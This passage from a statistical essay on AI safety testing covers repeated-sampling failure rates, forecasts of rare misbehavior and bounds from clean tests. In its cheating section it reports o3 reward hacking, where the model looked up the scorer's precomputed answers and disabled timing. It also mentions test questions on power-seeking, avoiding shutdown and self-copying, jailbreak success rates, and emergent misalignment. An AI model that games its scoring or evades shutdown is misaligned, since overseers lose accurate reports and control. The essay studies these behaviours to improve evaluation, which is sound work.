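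Running the judge several times on each response reduces only random errors. If each run has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, the majority of three runs is wrong about 0.7 percent of the time. But if the judge misinterprets a request, it will usually make the same error in all three runs.

The human check should use responses from the test itself. Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared their main judge with one person's labels on 100 responses and got a kappa of 0.68. But those responses came from an earlier project with different models, and none came from repeated sampling. They say a check on their own data is still needed.

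### Split halves and the worst contexts

A tester who wants to name the bad contexts needs to know how far to trust each context's observed rate. One way to find out is to divide each context's samples at random into two halves, calculate the failure rate in each half, and correlate the two rates across contexts. This correlation is the *split-half reliability*. (A study of identically trained models, discussed later, also uses split halves.)

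With h samples in each half, the expected correlation is

hρ / [1 + (h−1)ρ]

For ρ = 0.4 and five samples in each half, the correlation between the halves is r = 0.77. The full set of ten samples is more reliable than either half, with a reliability of 2r/(1+r), or 0.87 here.

Reliability and ρ are easy to confuse. With 50 samples in each half, a ρ of 0.1 gives a correlation of 0.85 between the halves. The tester has measured each context's rate precisely, but a single response is still mostly unpredictable. The tester can convert the correlation r to ρ with the formula ρ = r/[h − (h−1)r], where h is the number of samples in each half.

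In a two-stage test, fresh samples correct for the chance failures that make some contexts look worse than they are. Splitting the existing samples into halves makes the same correction without extra samples. In data set A, the six contexts with the most failures have 13 failures in 60 samples, a rate of 22 percent. If every context really has a 10 percent rate, the rate in these six is higher only by chance. Testing more contexts makes the highest observed rates even more misleading. Among 1,000 contexts that all have a 10 percent rate, the one with the most failures will usually have at least five in ten samples.

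The solution is to pick the worst contexts using one half of the samples and calculate their failure rate from the other half.

Suppose a tester does this with ten samples per context from the beta population with μ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.4, and picks every context that failed at least three times in the first five samples. On average, these contexts fail 74 percent of the time in the first half and about 60 percent in the second. The tester should report the second figure. To use all the data, the tester can swap the halves, repeat the procedure, and average the two results.

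The drop from 74 to 60 percent follows from the reliability. On average, a context's distance from the mean rate is multiplied by the reliability in new samples, so the expected rate is 0.1 + 0.77 × (0.74 − 0.1), or about 0.6. When no new samples are available, the same rule gives a better estimate for a single context than its observed rate. In data set C, where the reliability is 0.87, the context with eight failures in ten samples has an observed rate of 80 percent but an estimated rate of 0.1 + 0.87 × 0.7, or 71 percent. For a context with no failures, the estimate is about 1 percent instead of zero.

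Comparing split halves can't reveal the judge's consistent mistakes, because they appear in both halves. If the judge wrongly marks every response in a context as misbehavior, the failure rate will be 100 percent in each half, so a person should read some of the responses before anyone tries to fix the model's behavior there.

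## Measuring behavior that most contexts never show

The pair method and the beta-binomial model both need some observed failures. When a model never misbehaves during a test, the counts are all zero and contain no information about ρ. They still put an upper bound on the mean rate, but that bound depends on ρ.

### What a test with no failures proves

If a tester takes 100 samples from each of 1,000 contexts and sees no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on μ is the mean failure rate at which the chance of seeing no failures would be 5 percent.

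If every context has the same failure rate, the 100,000 samples are independent, and the chance of no failures is (1−μ)^100,000. This equals 5 percent when μ is about 3 in 100,000, which is therefore the 95 percent upper bound on μ. If each context always or never fails, every later sample from a context repeats the first result. The chance of no failures is then (1−μ)^1,000, and the bound is about 3 in 1,000 no matter how many samples are taken per context.

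In general, a context with rate p shows no failures in k samples with probability (1−p)^k. For n contexts, the chance of a clean test is E[(1−p)^k] multiplied by itself n times. Since (1−p)^k is never larger than 1−p, its average is never larger than 1−μ. So the bound of 3 in 1,000 is safe for any distribution of rates. For 1,000 contexts and 100 samples each, the bounds are:

| Per-context rates | ρ | Upper bound on μ |
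|---|---|---|
| The same in every context | 0 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Beta distribution | 0.4 | 44 in 100,000 |
| Either 0 or 40 percent | 0.4 | 120 in 100,000 |
| Either 0 or 100 percent | 1 | 300 in 100,000 |

The two middle rows have the same ρ, but one bound is almost three times the other. For a given μ and ρ, a clean test is most likely when every context that can fail has the same rate, as in the population with rates of 0 or 40 percent. A tester who knew that ρ was 0.4 could therefore use the bound of 120 in 100,000 without assuming how rates are distributed across contexts. But a tester can't estimate ρ from a clean test, so without outside information the bound is still 3 in 1,000.

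The extra samples do help rule out contexts with moderate rates. A context that fails 3 percent of the time will usually pass a single sample, but it has a 95 percent chance of failing at least once in 100. The clean test therefore shows that no more than about 3 contexts in 1,000 have a rate of 3 percent or higher.

A few clean samples prove very little about a single context. In an example from *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), a small batch of responses to one prompt contained no harmful ones, yet the 95 percent interval for p(x) went up to 26 percent, the upper limit that 12 responses with no harmful ones would give.

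In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how far a clean result, one that shows no harm, should change a tester's mind. If the harm rate is either 1 percent or 0.5 percent, 458 clean trials favor the lower rate by 10 to 1. If it is either 0.1 percent or 0.05 percent, 520 clean trials favor the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is half that, even 100,000 clean trials can't double the odds in favor of the lower rate.

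Kaur's calculations assume that the trials are roughly independent, but repeated samples from one context aren't independent if ρ is above 0. Unless there is evidence that ρ is close to 0, a tester should use the number of contexts as the number of trials, rather than the number of samples.

### Three ways to describe a rare risk

A test can contain more information than its count of failures, because some contexts come closer to failing than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these near misses to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. Most of them worked at Anthropic. They call a context a query and p(x) its elicitation probability, and they define three quantities:

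- The *worst-query risk* is the highest p(x) among n deployment queries.
- The *behavior frequency* is the share of queries whose p(x) is above some threshold τ.
- The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n queries once. It equals 1 minus the product of all the (1−p(x)).

For a mean rate of 1 in 10,000 and a deployment of 10,000 queries, the two extremes look like this:

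| Quantity | Every query has the same rate | Each query always or never fails |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.01% | 100% if a bad query comes up, otherwise 0 |
| Behavior frequency, τ = 50% | 0 | 0.01% |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 100% if a bad query comes up, otherwise 0 |

The chance that a bad query comes up is also 63 percent, so before anyone knows which queries will arrive, the aggregate risk is the same at both extremes. This is the earlier result that only μ matters when each copy has its own context. The extremes differ in worst-query risk and behavior frequency.

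Jones and colleagues found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single query has a high failure rate. For example, if each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is over 99 percent. A developer would find no bad context to fix, and blocking the riskiest queries would hardly help. Someone who wanted a harmful answer could get one by sending enough queries.

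### Extending a line from the ten highest rates

The worst query in a large deployment is usually worse than any query in the test. To predict how much worse, Jones and colleagues look at how quickly the highest rates rise within the test:

1. Estimate p(x) for each of the m test queries.
2. Convert each rate to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, find the *survival probability* S, the share of queries that score at least that high. For the i-th highest score this is about i/(m+1).
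4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points by least squares.
5. For a deployment of n queries, find the score at which the line reaches log(1/n), which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Convert it back to a rate with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Here is an invented example. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest rate is 1 percent and the tenth highest is 0.1 percent, and the fitted line passes through both points. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then raises the score by 0.41:

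| Number of queries, n | Score ψ | Rate that one query in n exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (observed) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (observed) | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.72 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −0.31 | 26% |

The last column gives the forecast of the worst-query risk. To forecast the behavior frequency, the tester uses the same line but starts with a rate and finds the share of queries predicted to exceed it. For a rate of 13 percent, that share is one query in 100,000. To forecast the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate deployments by randomly drawing ordinary rates from the test and extreme rates from the line.

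The double logarithm keeps every forecast between 0 and 1, however far the line extends. The reason to expect a straight line is *extreme value theory*, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that falls exponentially, so the logarithm of S falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel type by a loose analogy with how language models improve during training, so the main support for it is how well the forecasts turned out.

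### How accurate the forecasts were

The first experiments were about misuse. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help with any request wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues measured rates on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, which had not been trained as assistants. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared these forecasts with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. For the aggregate risk, they simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries by drawing some queries more than once.

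They compared their method with a *log-normal* fit, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries. Ordinary queries dominate that fit, while the line depends only on the ten riskiest. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low:

| Experiment | Quantity | Line through ten highest | Log-normal fit |
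|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, probability of one harmful sentence | Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, probability of one harmful sentence | Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misuse, probability of a keyword | Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, repeated sampling | Worst-query risk | 0.17 | not possible |
| Misaligned actions | Worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions | Behavior frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

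An error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, which is large for a safety estimate. But Jones and colleagues report that 72 percent of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been far off. The line's forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal fit. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

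The repeated-sampling experiment is closest to the tests described so far. Jones and colleagues took 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and measured the share that failed, meaning they contained a keyword for the topic. A query with no failures has a score of minus infinity and can't be used to fit the line, so they took 500 responses per query for topics where fewer than ten queries had any failures. The log-normal fit needs a finite score for every query, so it didn't work at all.

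The evaluation included only topics where the highest rate in a first small test was below 50 percent. When the highest rate rose above 50 percent in the simulated deployment, the forecast had predicted this 75 percent of the time. The forecast's average error in the worst-query risk, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.17 according to the paper's main text and 0.12 according to its appendix. Using the highest rate in the small test as the forecast gave an error of 0.29.

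The small logarithmic error in this experiment is partly due to the sampling. With 100 responses per query, the lowest observed rate above zero is 1 percent, so two nonzero observed rates can't differ by more than two orders of magnitude. Chance also inflates the highest observed rates. If all 10,000 queries had a true rate of 10 percent, the highest observed rate would be about 23 percent. The experiment compared forecasts with observed rates, so it doesn't show how well the forecasts predict true rates.

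For the misaligned-action experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 fields, such as sales and medicine. Jones and colleagues combined these with 107 questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying the model's own data elsewhere. Each question had two possible answers, and p(x) was the probability of the misaligned one. The forecasts were less accurate in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had raised p(x) above 50 percent. In those cases, their logarithmic error in worst-query risk was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal fit. When the researchers averaged each prompt's results over ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate.

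All of these models date from 2024 and are several generations old. The calculation works for any model, but the errors in the table may not apply to current ones.

### Token probabilities in place of samples

Most of these experiments did not sample responses. A developer can see the probability that a model gives each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the complete response, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. If a response has ten tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.5 given the tokens before it, the whole response has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The model can score all the tokens of a given response in one pass, so even a probability of one in a billion takes very little compute to calculate.

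This gives the exact p(x) when the misbehavior is a single known output, as in Miller's shortcut for choices between two options. Jones and colleagues did this for the misaligned actions. The developer has to adjust the probabilities for the deployment's temperature and other sampling settings. The shortcut fails for models that reason before answering, because the answer's probability depends on reasoning the model has not yet written.

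For misuse, Jones and colleagues wrote one harmful sentence per topic and computed its probability. This leaves out outputs that give the same information in a different word order or add a polite opening before the sentence, so the result is a lower limit on p(x) and can be far too low. It can also rank queries incorrectly, because a query may make harmful answers likely in general but that sentence unlikely.

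The keyword measure has the opposite problem. It is the probability of the one revealing word, given that the model has already written the sentence up to that point, so it can be high even for a model that would almost never start the sentence. The measure is suitable only when a user can write the beginning of the model's response.

The exact rate of harmful responses is the sum of their probabilities, but there are far too many to add up. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that GPT-2 Small, an early language model, can write about 10^47 different sequences of ten tokens. Plain sampling isn't practical for very rare failures either. According to Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, a reliable estimate of a rate near 1 in 100,000 may take about a million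 samples. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports 8 failures in 100,000 runs for one model, which gives a 95 percent interval of 3 to 16 in 100,000.

*Importance sampling* is a compromise between the two approaches. The tester samples from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then uses token probabilities to correct for the alteration. If the altered model writes a particular harmful response with probability 0.02 and the original with probability 0.00001, each appearance of that response counts as 0.0005 of a failure. The average count across all samples estimates the original model's p(x) and includes every wording that the judge recognizes as harmful. If the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure that the original produces, most estimates will be too low.

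*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used this method to replace the single target sentence. It matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and needed about 500 to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. Because it needed so few samples, the paper could estimate rates for 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request to the model Phi-4, the rate was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst rewording. A tiny p(x) for one exact wording is therefore weak evidence that the request is safe.

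Yang and colleagues estimated rates as low as 1 in a billion by retraining the model to produce the rare event more often, though only for simple events and models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues kept the original model but paused its responses at intervals and had it generate more continuations of the ones that seemed likely to end in failure. Both methods, like the steering used in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, need access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

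### Where the straight line breaks

Jones and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Choosing between two written answers may not predict what a model would do in an open-ended task. The test queries came from the same population as the simulated deployment, and real users may behave differently. The forecast also depends on only ten values, so another test of the same size can give quite a different line. Averaging forecasts over many test sets reduced the error in the behavior frequency for misuse from 0.80 to 0.38.

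A tester with only one test set can't do that, but they can refit the line to the five or the twenty highest rates and see whether the forecast changes much. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) includes a similar check and a test of how well the curve fits in its protocol for a related method.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user messages marked as toxic. Their p(x) was the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a line fitted to 250 messages predicted a worst-query risk 1.8 orders of magnitude below the actual worst-query risk among 2,050 other messages.

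They trace the errors to three causes. First, because test sets differ by chance, a line fitted to ten points gives forecasts that are too high on average. Second, if the true relationship is curved, the forecast can be too high or too low. Third, if the test set lacks a rare, risky kind of query, the line describes only the other queries and the forecast is too low. For example, if one query in 10,000 is of the risky kind, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90 percent chance of containing none, while a deployment of 90,000 will contain about nine.

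Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest rates follow the line. In two artificial settings, a password game and a simple grid world, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60 and lowered the worst-case risk.

The method depends on near misses, so it works least well when each context either always or never fails. In that case, every context in a clean test has a failure rate of exactly zero, and the tester has no scores to fit a line to, even though one context in 1,000 might fail every time. Beta-binomial extrapolation has the same weakness, and *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that its predictions beyond the number of samples taken depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. Without near misses, the tester has only the bound of 3/n and can lower it only by testing more contexts.

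## What repeated sampling has found in real models

Studies that sample the same contexts repeatedly rarely report ρ, but several publish enough figures to calculate or bound it. All the values of ρ in this section come from such calculations. They range from almost 0 to above 0.9, even among studies of harmful requests.

### Refusals of harmful requests

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests from two public collections to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged each of the 70,080 responses to be a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

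On average, 24.9 percent of requests got more than one label across the 20 responses. This share, which Larsen calls the flip rate, is a poor guide to ρ. A request that a model answers 2 percent of the time has a 33 percent chance of getting both answers and refusals in 20 samples, and a higher chance with more samples. If it gets both, the flip rate counts it the same as a request that the model answers half the time.

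Larsen also published how large the majority was for the average request, and this puts much tighter limits on ρ. If partial help counts as a failure, every response has a yes/no outcome, and the calculation goes as follows:

1. Let q be the share of a request's 20 responses that got the less common label. The average q over all requests and models was 3.2 percent, and 17.8 percent of requests had a q above zero.
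2. The estimated within-context variance of a request is q(1−q) × 20/19. Since q can't exceed one half, the average is at least 0.032 × 0.5 × 20/19, or 0.017. The average is largest if every request with both labels has the same q, which would be 18 percent. It is then 0.028.
3. The four models failed to refuse between 7.5 and 21.5 percent of the time, so the total variance, μ(1−μ), averages 0.139.
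4. Within-context variance is therefore 12 to 20 percent of the total, and ρ is between 0.80 and 0.88.

Most of these requests have a rate close to 0 or close to 1. If only full compliance counts as a failure, the same steps give a ρ of roughly 0.65 to 0.78. Of the 3,504 request-model pairs, 13 percent produced full compliance at least once, but only about 1.6 percent did so in all 20 responses.

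The average hides a large difference between models:

| Model | Responses that were not refusals | Requests with more than one label | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.5% | 18.4% | at least 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.7% | 27.3% | at least 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.7% | 26.3% | at least 0.67 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7.5% | 27.7% | about 0.27 to 0.61 |

The limits are wide because the published figures for single models use all three labels, and merging two labels can make the responses to a request look more consistent. Merging matters little for Qwen 3, which complied fully in only 1 percent of its responses. Qwen 3 refused more often than the other three models and would look the safest by failure rate alone. Its label changed on about as many requests as Llama's, so their flip rates are almost the same, but its failures are much less predictable from the request than Llama's are.

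For the other three models combined, the figures put ρ between 0.84 and 0.93.

Larsen concludes that one response per request is not enough. A single response from Llama, at a randomly chosen temperature, matched the majority label for that request only 92.5 percent of the time. That is a good reason to take more samples when labeling individual requests, but with a ρ of 0.80 to 0.88, taking three responses per request instead of one reduces the standard error of the mean rate by only 4 to 7 percent.

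In an exploratory analysis, Larsen also sorted the requests by keyword and found that copyright requests were by far the least stable. For 89.3 percent of the 112 copyright requests, the most common type of response appeared in fewer than 16 of 20 samples. This was true of none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Much of the within-context variance may therefore come from requests where it isn't clear whether an answer would be harmful.

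### Temperature and the judge

Larsen's 20 responses mix four temperatures, so these values of ρ describe a deployment whose temperature varies in the same way. At a fixed temperature, five responses per request gave these flip rates:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
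| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

A model is more consistent in each context at lower temperatures, so ρ should be higher. But even at temperature zero, between 5 and 12 percent of requests got more than one label.

How much the text varies between repeated requests depends partly on the model. Llama gave exactly the same text all five times for 73.4 percent of requests, while Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6 percent. Larsen suspects that rounding differences on the graphics processors cause the variation.

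The judge also caused some of the flips. It ran at its default temperature of 1, so it could label identical texts differently. This happened for 1 of the 643 requests where Llama's five responses matched exactly, and for 9 of the 154 where Qwen 2.5's did. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero. If its labels varied as often on the other requests, it would account for about 51 of the 81. Nobody has checked this, and responses that differ may be harder or easier to judge than ones that match.

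A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labeled the responses of two of the models. It agreed with Claude on 89.1 percent of about 35,000 responses, with a kappa of 0.62. The largest group of disagreements was 1,580 responses that Llama labeled as refusals and Claude labeled as partial help. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for these two models fell from 26.8 to 17.5 percent. Judge error doesn't necessarily explain the 9.3-point drop, because judges also disagree about responses that really are borderline.

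Larsen's data can be used to estimate the judge's random errors but not its consistent ones. Without human labels, the value of 0.80 to 0.88 describes the model and the judge together.

### The same model with a much lower ρ

An earlier example suggests how much the choice of requests matters. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reported that Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful output for 1.6 percent of 313 queries when it answered each query once, and for 74.0 percent when it answered each 10,000 times. A beta distribution that matches both figures has α = 0.2 and β = 12.3, so ρ is about 0.07.

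This estimate of ρ is rough. The 1.6 percent comes from only five queries and is compatible with a mean rate anywhere from 0.5 to 3.7 percent, which puts ρ between 0.02 and 0.18. The estimate also depends on the beta shape. Even so, it is far below the minimum of 0.71 for the same model in Larsen's data.

The two tests used different requests and judges, and Larsen counted partial help as a failure. Requests that a model nearly always answers at least in part have failure rates near 1, so including many of them raises ρ. When a test set has few such requests, most failures come from requests that the model answers occasionally. A value of ρ for Llama 3.1 8B therefore can't be interpreted without the list of requests and the definition of a failure. Feng and colleagues' fits to jailbreak attempts also show this, with implied values of ρ from 0.06 to 0.63.

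### Prompts that stay risky after retraining

A high ρ means that contexts differ in their failure rates, but ρ alone doesn't identify the cause, which could be the prompts, the training data, or an accident of one training run. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated these causes by training 150 small models in closely controlled ways.

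Chang and colleagues started with base models that other researchers had trained on 25 different data sets, with three one-billion-parameter models per data set. The three differed only in the random seed, which set the model's initial weights and the order of its training data. Chang and colleagues then gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. They sampled 20 responses from each finished model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and a judge decided whether each response was a refusal.

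This gives every model a profile, a list of its non-refusal rates on all the prompts. The average correlation between two models' profiles depended on what the models had in common:

| What the two models share | Correlation of their profiles |
|---|---|
| The base model | 0.984 |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Repeating the safety training hardly changed which prompts got through, but repeating the pretraining changed it noticeably, even with the same data. Also changing the data made little further difference. The results were similar for models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and with a different set of safety training data.

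Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed on their own hardware. The three models' profiles were barely more alike than those of models trained from different seeds, so small numerical differences during training are apparently enough to change which prompts work.

Of 91 jailbreak templates, the most effective one on a given model was also the most effective on another model from the same base in 67 percent of pairs. With a new pretraining seed, this fell to 27 percent. The agreement between models from the same base is good evidence that differences between contexts are real and stable, because the models wouldn't agree so closely if the per-prompt rates were mostly noise or depended on small details of the safety training. A developer who has found a list of prompts that elicit misbehavior can expect most of them to keep doing so after repeating the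 same safety training, but will need to check the list again after a new pretraining run.

The change is smaller for the worst prompts as a group. Chang and colleagues used half of a model's samples to pick the 10 percent of prompts it answered most often, and the other half to measure its rate on those prompts. A model from the same base answered them 99.4 percent as often as the first model, and a model from a different pretraining run answered them 93.1 percent as often. The exact ranking changes between runs, but prompts that are very risky for one model tend to be risky for the other.

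A judge's consistent errors could also make two similar models look alike. To check this, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 responses from four models without seeing the judge's labels. Models from the same base still agreed more than models from different pretraining runs, with a correlation 0.156 higher under the human labels and 0.203 higher under the judge's.

### Why a correlation of 0.984 is not a ρ of 0.984

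The correlation between two models' profiles measures whether they fail in the same contexts, while ρ measures how much a single model's misbehavior rate varies between contexts. Either can be high while the other is low.

Suppose two models each fail 9 percent of the time in one half of the contexts and 11 percent in the other half, and the halves are the same for both models. Their true rates correlate perfectly, but ρ is only 0.001 for each model. Now suppose each model always fails in one context out of ten and never in the rest, but the contexts where one fails are unrelated to those where the other fails. Then ρ is 1 for both models, and the correlation between their true rates is 0.

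With only 20 samples per prompt, chance would keep the measured rates of even two identical models from correlating perfectly. Chang and colleagues remove this effect by dividing the observed correlation by √(R₁R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two profiles, estimated from split halves. So 0.984 estimates the correlation between the true rates and doesn't measure how random a single response is.

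In this calculation, it is the reliability that lets us infer ρ. When the reliability is high, a small change in it implies a large change in ρ. By the split-half formula, with 20 samples per prompt, a reliability of 0.90 would mean a ρ of 0.31, and a reliability of 0.98 would mean a ρ of 0.71.

When two models with the same mean rate and the same ρ receive the same context, their failures have a correlation of r × ρ, where r is the correlation between their profiles. With ρ = 0.4, the correlation is 0.4 for two copies of one model and 0.32 for two models from different pretraining runs on the same data. If models with billions more parameters behave like these, mixing separately trained models of the same design would reduce the correlation only slightly. Whether they do is very uncertain, since the largest model in the study had one billion parameters.

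### Cheating on tasks

Agents can fail by cheating as well as by answering harmful requests. METR, an organization that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how OpenAI's reasoning model o3 tried to get high scores without doing the work. In one run, METR asked o3 to write a fast program. The code o3 wrote looked up the correct answer, which the scoring software had already computed, and disabled part of the timing.

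METR tested o3 on two collections of research and software tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. The model cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST and in at least 30 percent of runs on RE-Bench, including every run of one task.

The collection a task comes from predicts some of the cheating. If a tester drew half of the runs from each collection, the mean rate would be about 15 percent, and the difference between the collections alone would give a ρ of 0.17. Differences between tasks within each collection would raise ρ.

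The task with a 100 percent rate shows how much further. If a task accounts for a share w of all runs and the model always cheats on it, then

ρ ≥ w(1−μ) / [(1−w)μ]

The right-hand side equals ρ when all the other tasks share one rate. For example, if the task made up a seventh of RE-Bench runs and the overall rate was 30 percent, ρ would be at least 0.39. For HCAST, the published rate of 0.7 percent doesn't limit ρ, because it could come from a few tasks on which o3 always cheats or from many on which it rarely does.

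METR searched for cheating differently in the two collections. On RE-Bench, its staff inspected runs with unusually high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating. On HCAST, another model flagged suspicious runs for people to check. METR compared the flagging model with the inspection of high scores alone on a set of runs by an older model. Both methods found the same two cases, the flagging model found two more, and the inspection found one more. Neither method catches everything, so the true rates may be higher, but the difference between the methods is too small to explain the 43-fold gap between the collections.

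The gap more likely comes from the tasks. METR notes that agents on RE-Bench could see all the scoring code, that the tasks may have been harder, and that the software running the agent was different. In this report, all three are part of the context.

METR also tested whether changing the instructions would reduce cheating. On a task called Optimize LLM Foundry, it added one of four sentences to the prompt, ran o3 20 times with each, and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Telling the model not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, had almost no effect. When the added text presented the task as help for scientists whose results would matter in the real world, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs (95 percent interval, 46 to 88 percent).

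In this case, the task seems to matter much more than the wording, so the tester could define a context as a task and lose little. This doesn't hold for agents in general. When Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 just before a harmful act, the model went ahead in 25 of 25 samples, but in only 3 of 25 when explicitly instructed not to. In a population split equally between these two contexts, ρ would be nearly 0.8, and all the between-context variance would come from that one instruction.

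The o3 results are from 2025 and cover an early version of the model. Newer models may cheat more or less often, and on different tasks. The variation between tasks is still a good reason to report a separate cheating rate for each task instead of one rate for a whole collection.

### Rare misaligned answers

A behavior can be concentrated in a few contexts and still have a low ρ, if even those contexts rarely produce it. For any population,

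ρ ≤ (highest per-context rate − μ) / (1−μ)

ρ can never exceed the highest per-context rate, because p² is never more than p times that rate, and so the average of p² is at most μ times that rate.

In a study of emergent misalignment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. When they asked it eight questions with a formatting cue added, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, concentrated in two of the questions. Even if every misaligned answer had come from a single question, only 8 × 0.41, or 3.3, percent of the answers to that question would have been misaligned. So ρ was below 0.04, although the misalignment rate clearly depended on the question.

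For a developer, this case looks very different from o3's cheating. The two questions are worth investigating, but the model answers even those well most of the time, so removing the worst contexts wouldn't remove a predictable failure. Two copies of the model given the same question would almost never both fail. A rare behavior can have a high ρ only if it occurs at a high rate in some contexts, as with the unusual system prompts whose risk Jones and colleagues tried to forecast.

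### The share of error due to variance

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong outcome or by behaving unpredictably. They split failures into a consistent part and a random part, and their measure is closely related to ρ. Most of the work took place in a fellowship program at Anthropic.

They use the *bias-variance decomposition*, a standard tool in statistics. For each question, they sample a model at least 30 times. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct answer. Variance is how much the individual answers scatter around that average. The error is the squared bias plus the variance. Their measure, *error-incoherence*, is the variance summed over all questions divided by the error summed over all questions. It is 0 if the model answers each question the same way every time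 and close to 1 if its errors are almost entirely random.

For a yes/no misbehavior, we can write this measure in terms of μ and ρ. Let the outcome be 1 if the model misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't, so that the correct value is always 0. With squared error, a context with rate p has:

- an average outcome of p, and so a squared bias of p²
- a variance of p(1−p)
- a total error of p² + p(1−p), which is p

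Averaged over contexts, the error is μ and the variance is E[p(1−p)], the within-context variance. Since that is a share 1−ρ of the total variance μ(1−μ),

Error-incoherence = (1−ρ)μ(1−μ) / μ = (1−μ)(1−ρ)

For the three models with a 10 percent failure rate, the measure is 0.9 at ρ = 0, 0.54 at ρ = 0.4, and 0 at ρ = 1. When failures are rare, it is close to 1−ρ.

When failures are common, the two can differ a lot. A model that misbehaves in half its samples in every context has a ρ of 0, and nothing about the context helps predict its failures. But its error-incoherence is only 0.5, because the decomposition counts the other half of the error as bias, since the average outcome of 0.5 differs from the correct value of 0.

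The formula applies directly to only some of the results. For SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs for an agent to fix, Hägele and colleagues use squared error on whether each automated test passes, so the formula holds if each test counts as a context. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly use a different decomposition based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. This decomposition averages the logarithms of the model's probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves, and has no simple relation to ρ. They report that squared error gives similar trends. Even with squared error, a model that switches between several wrong answers gets a higher score than the yes/no formula would give, because the switching counts as variance.

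On the knowledge and science questions, the worked examples in the prompt also varied, so a "context" there is a question rather than an exact text, and some of the variance comes from the examples.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

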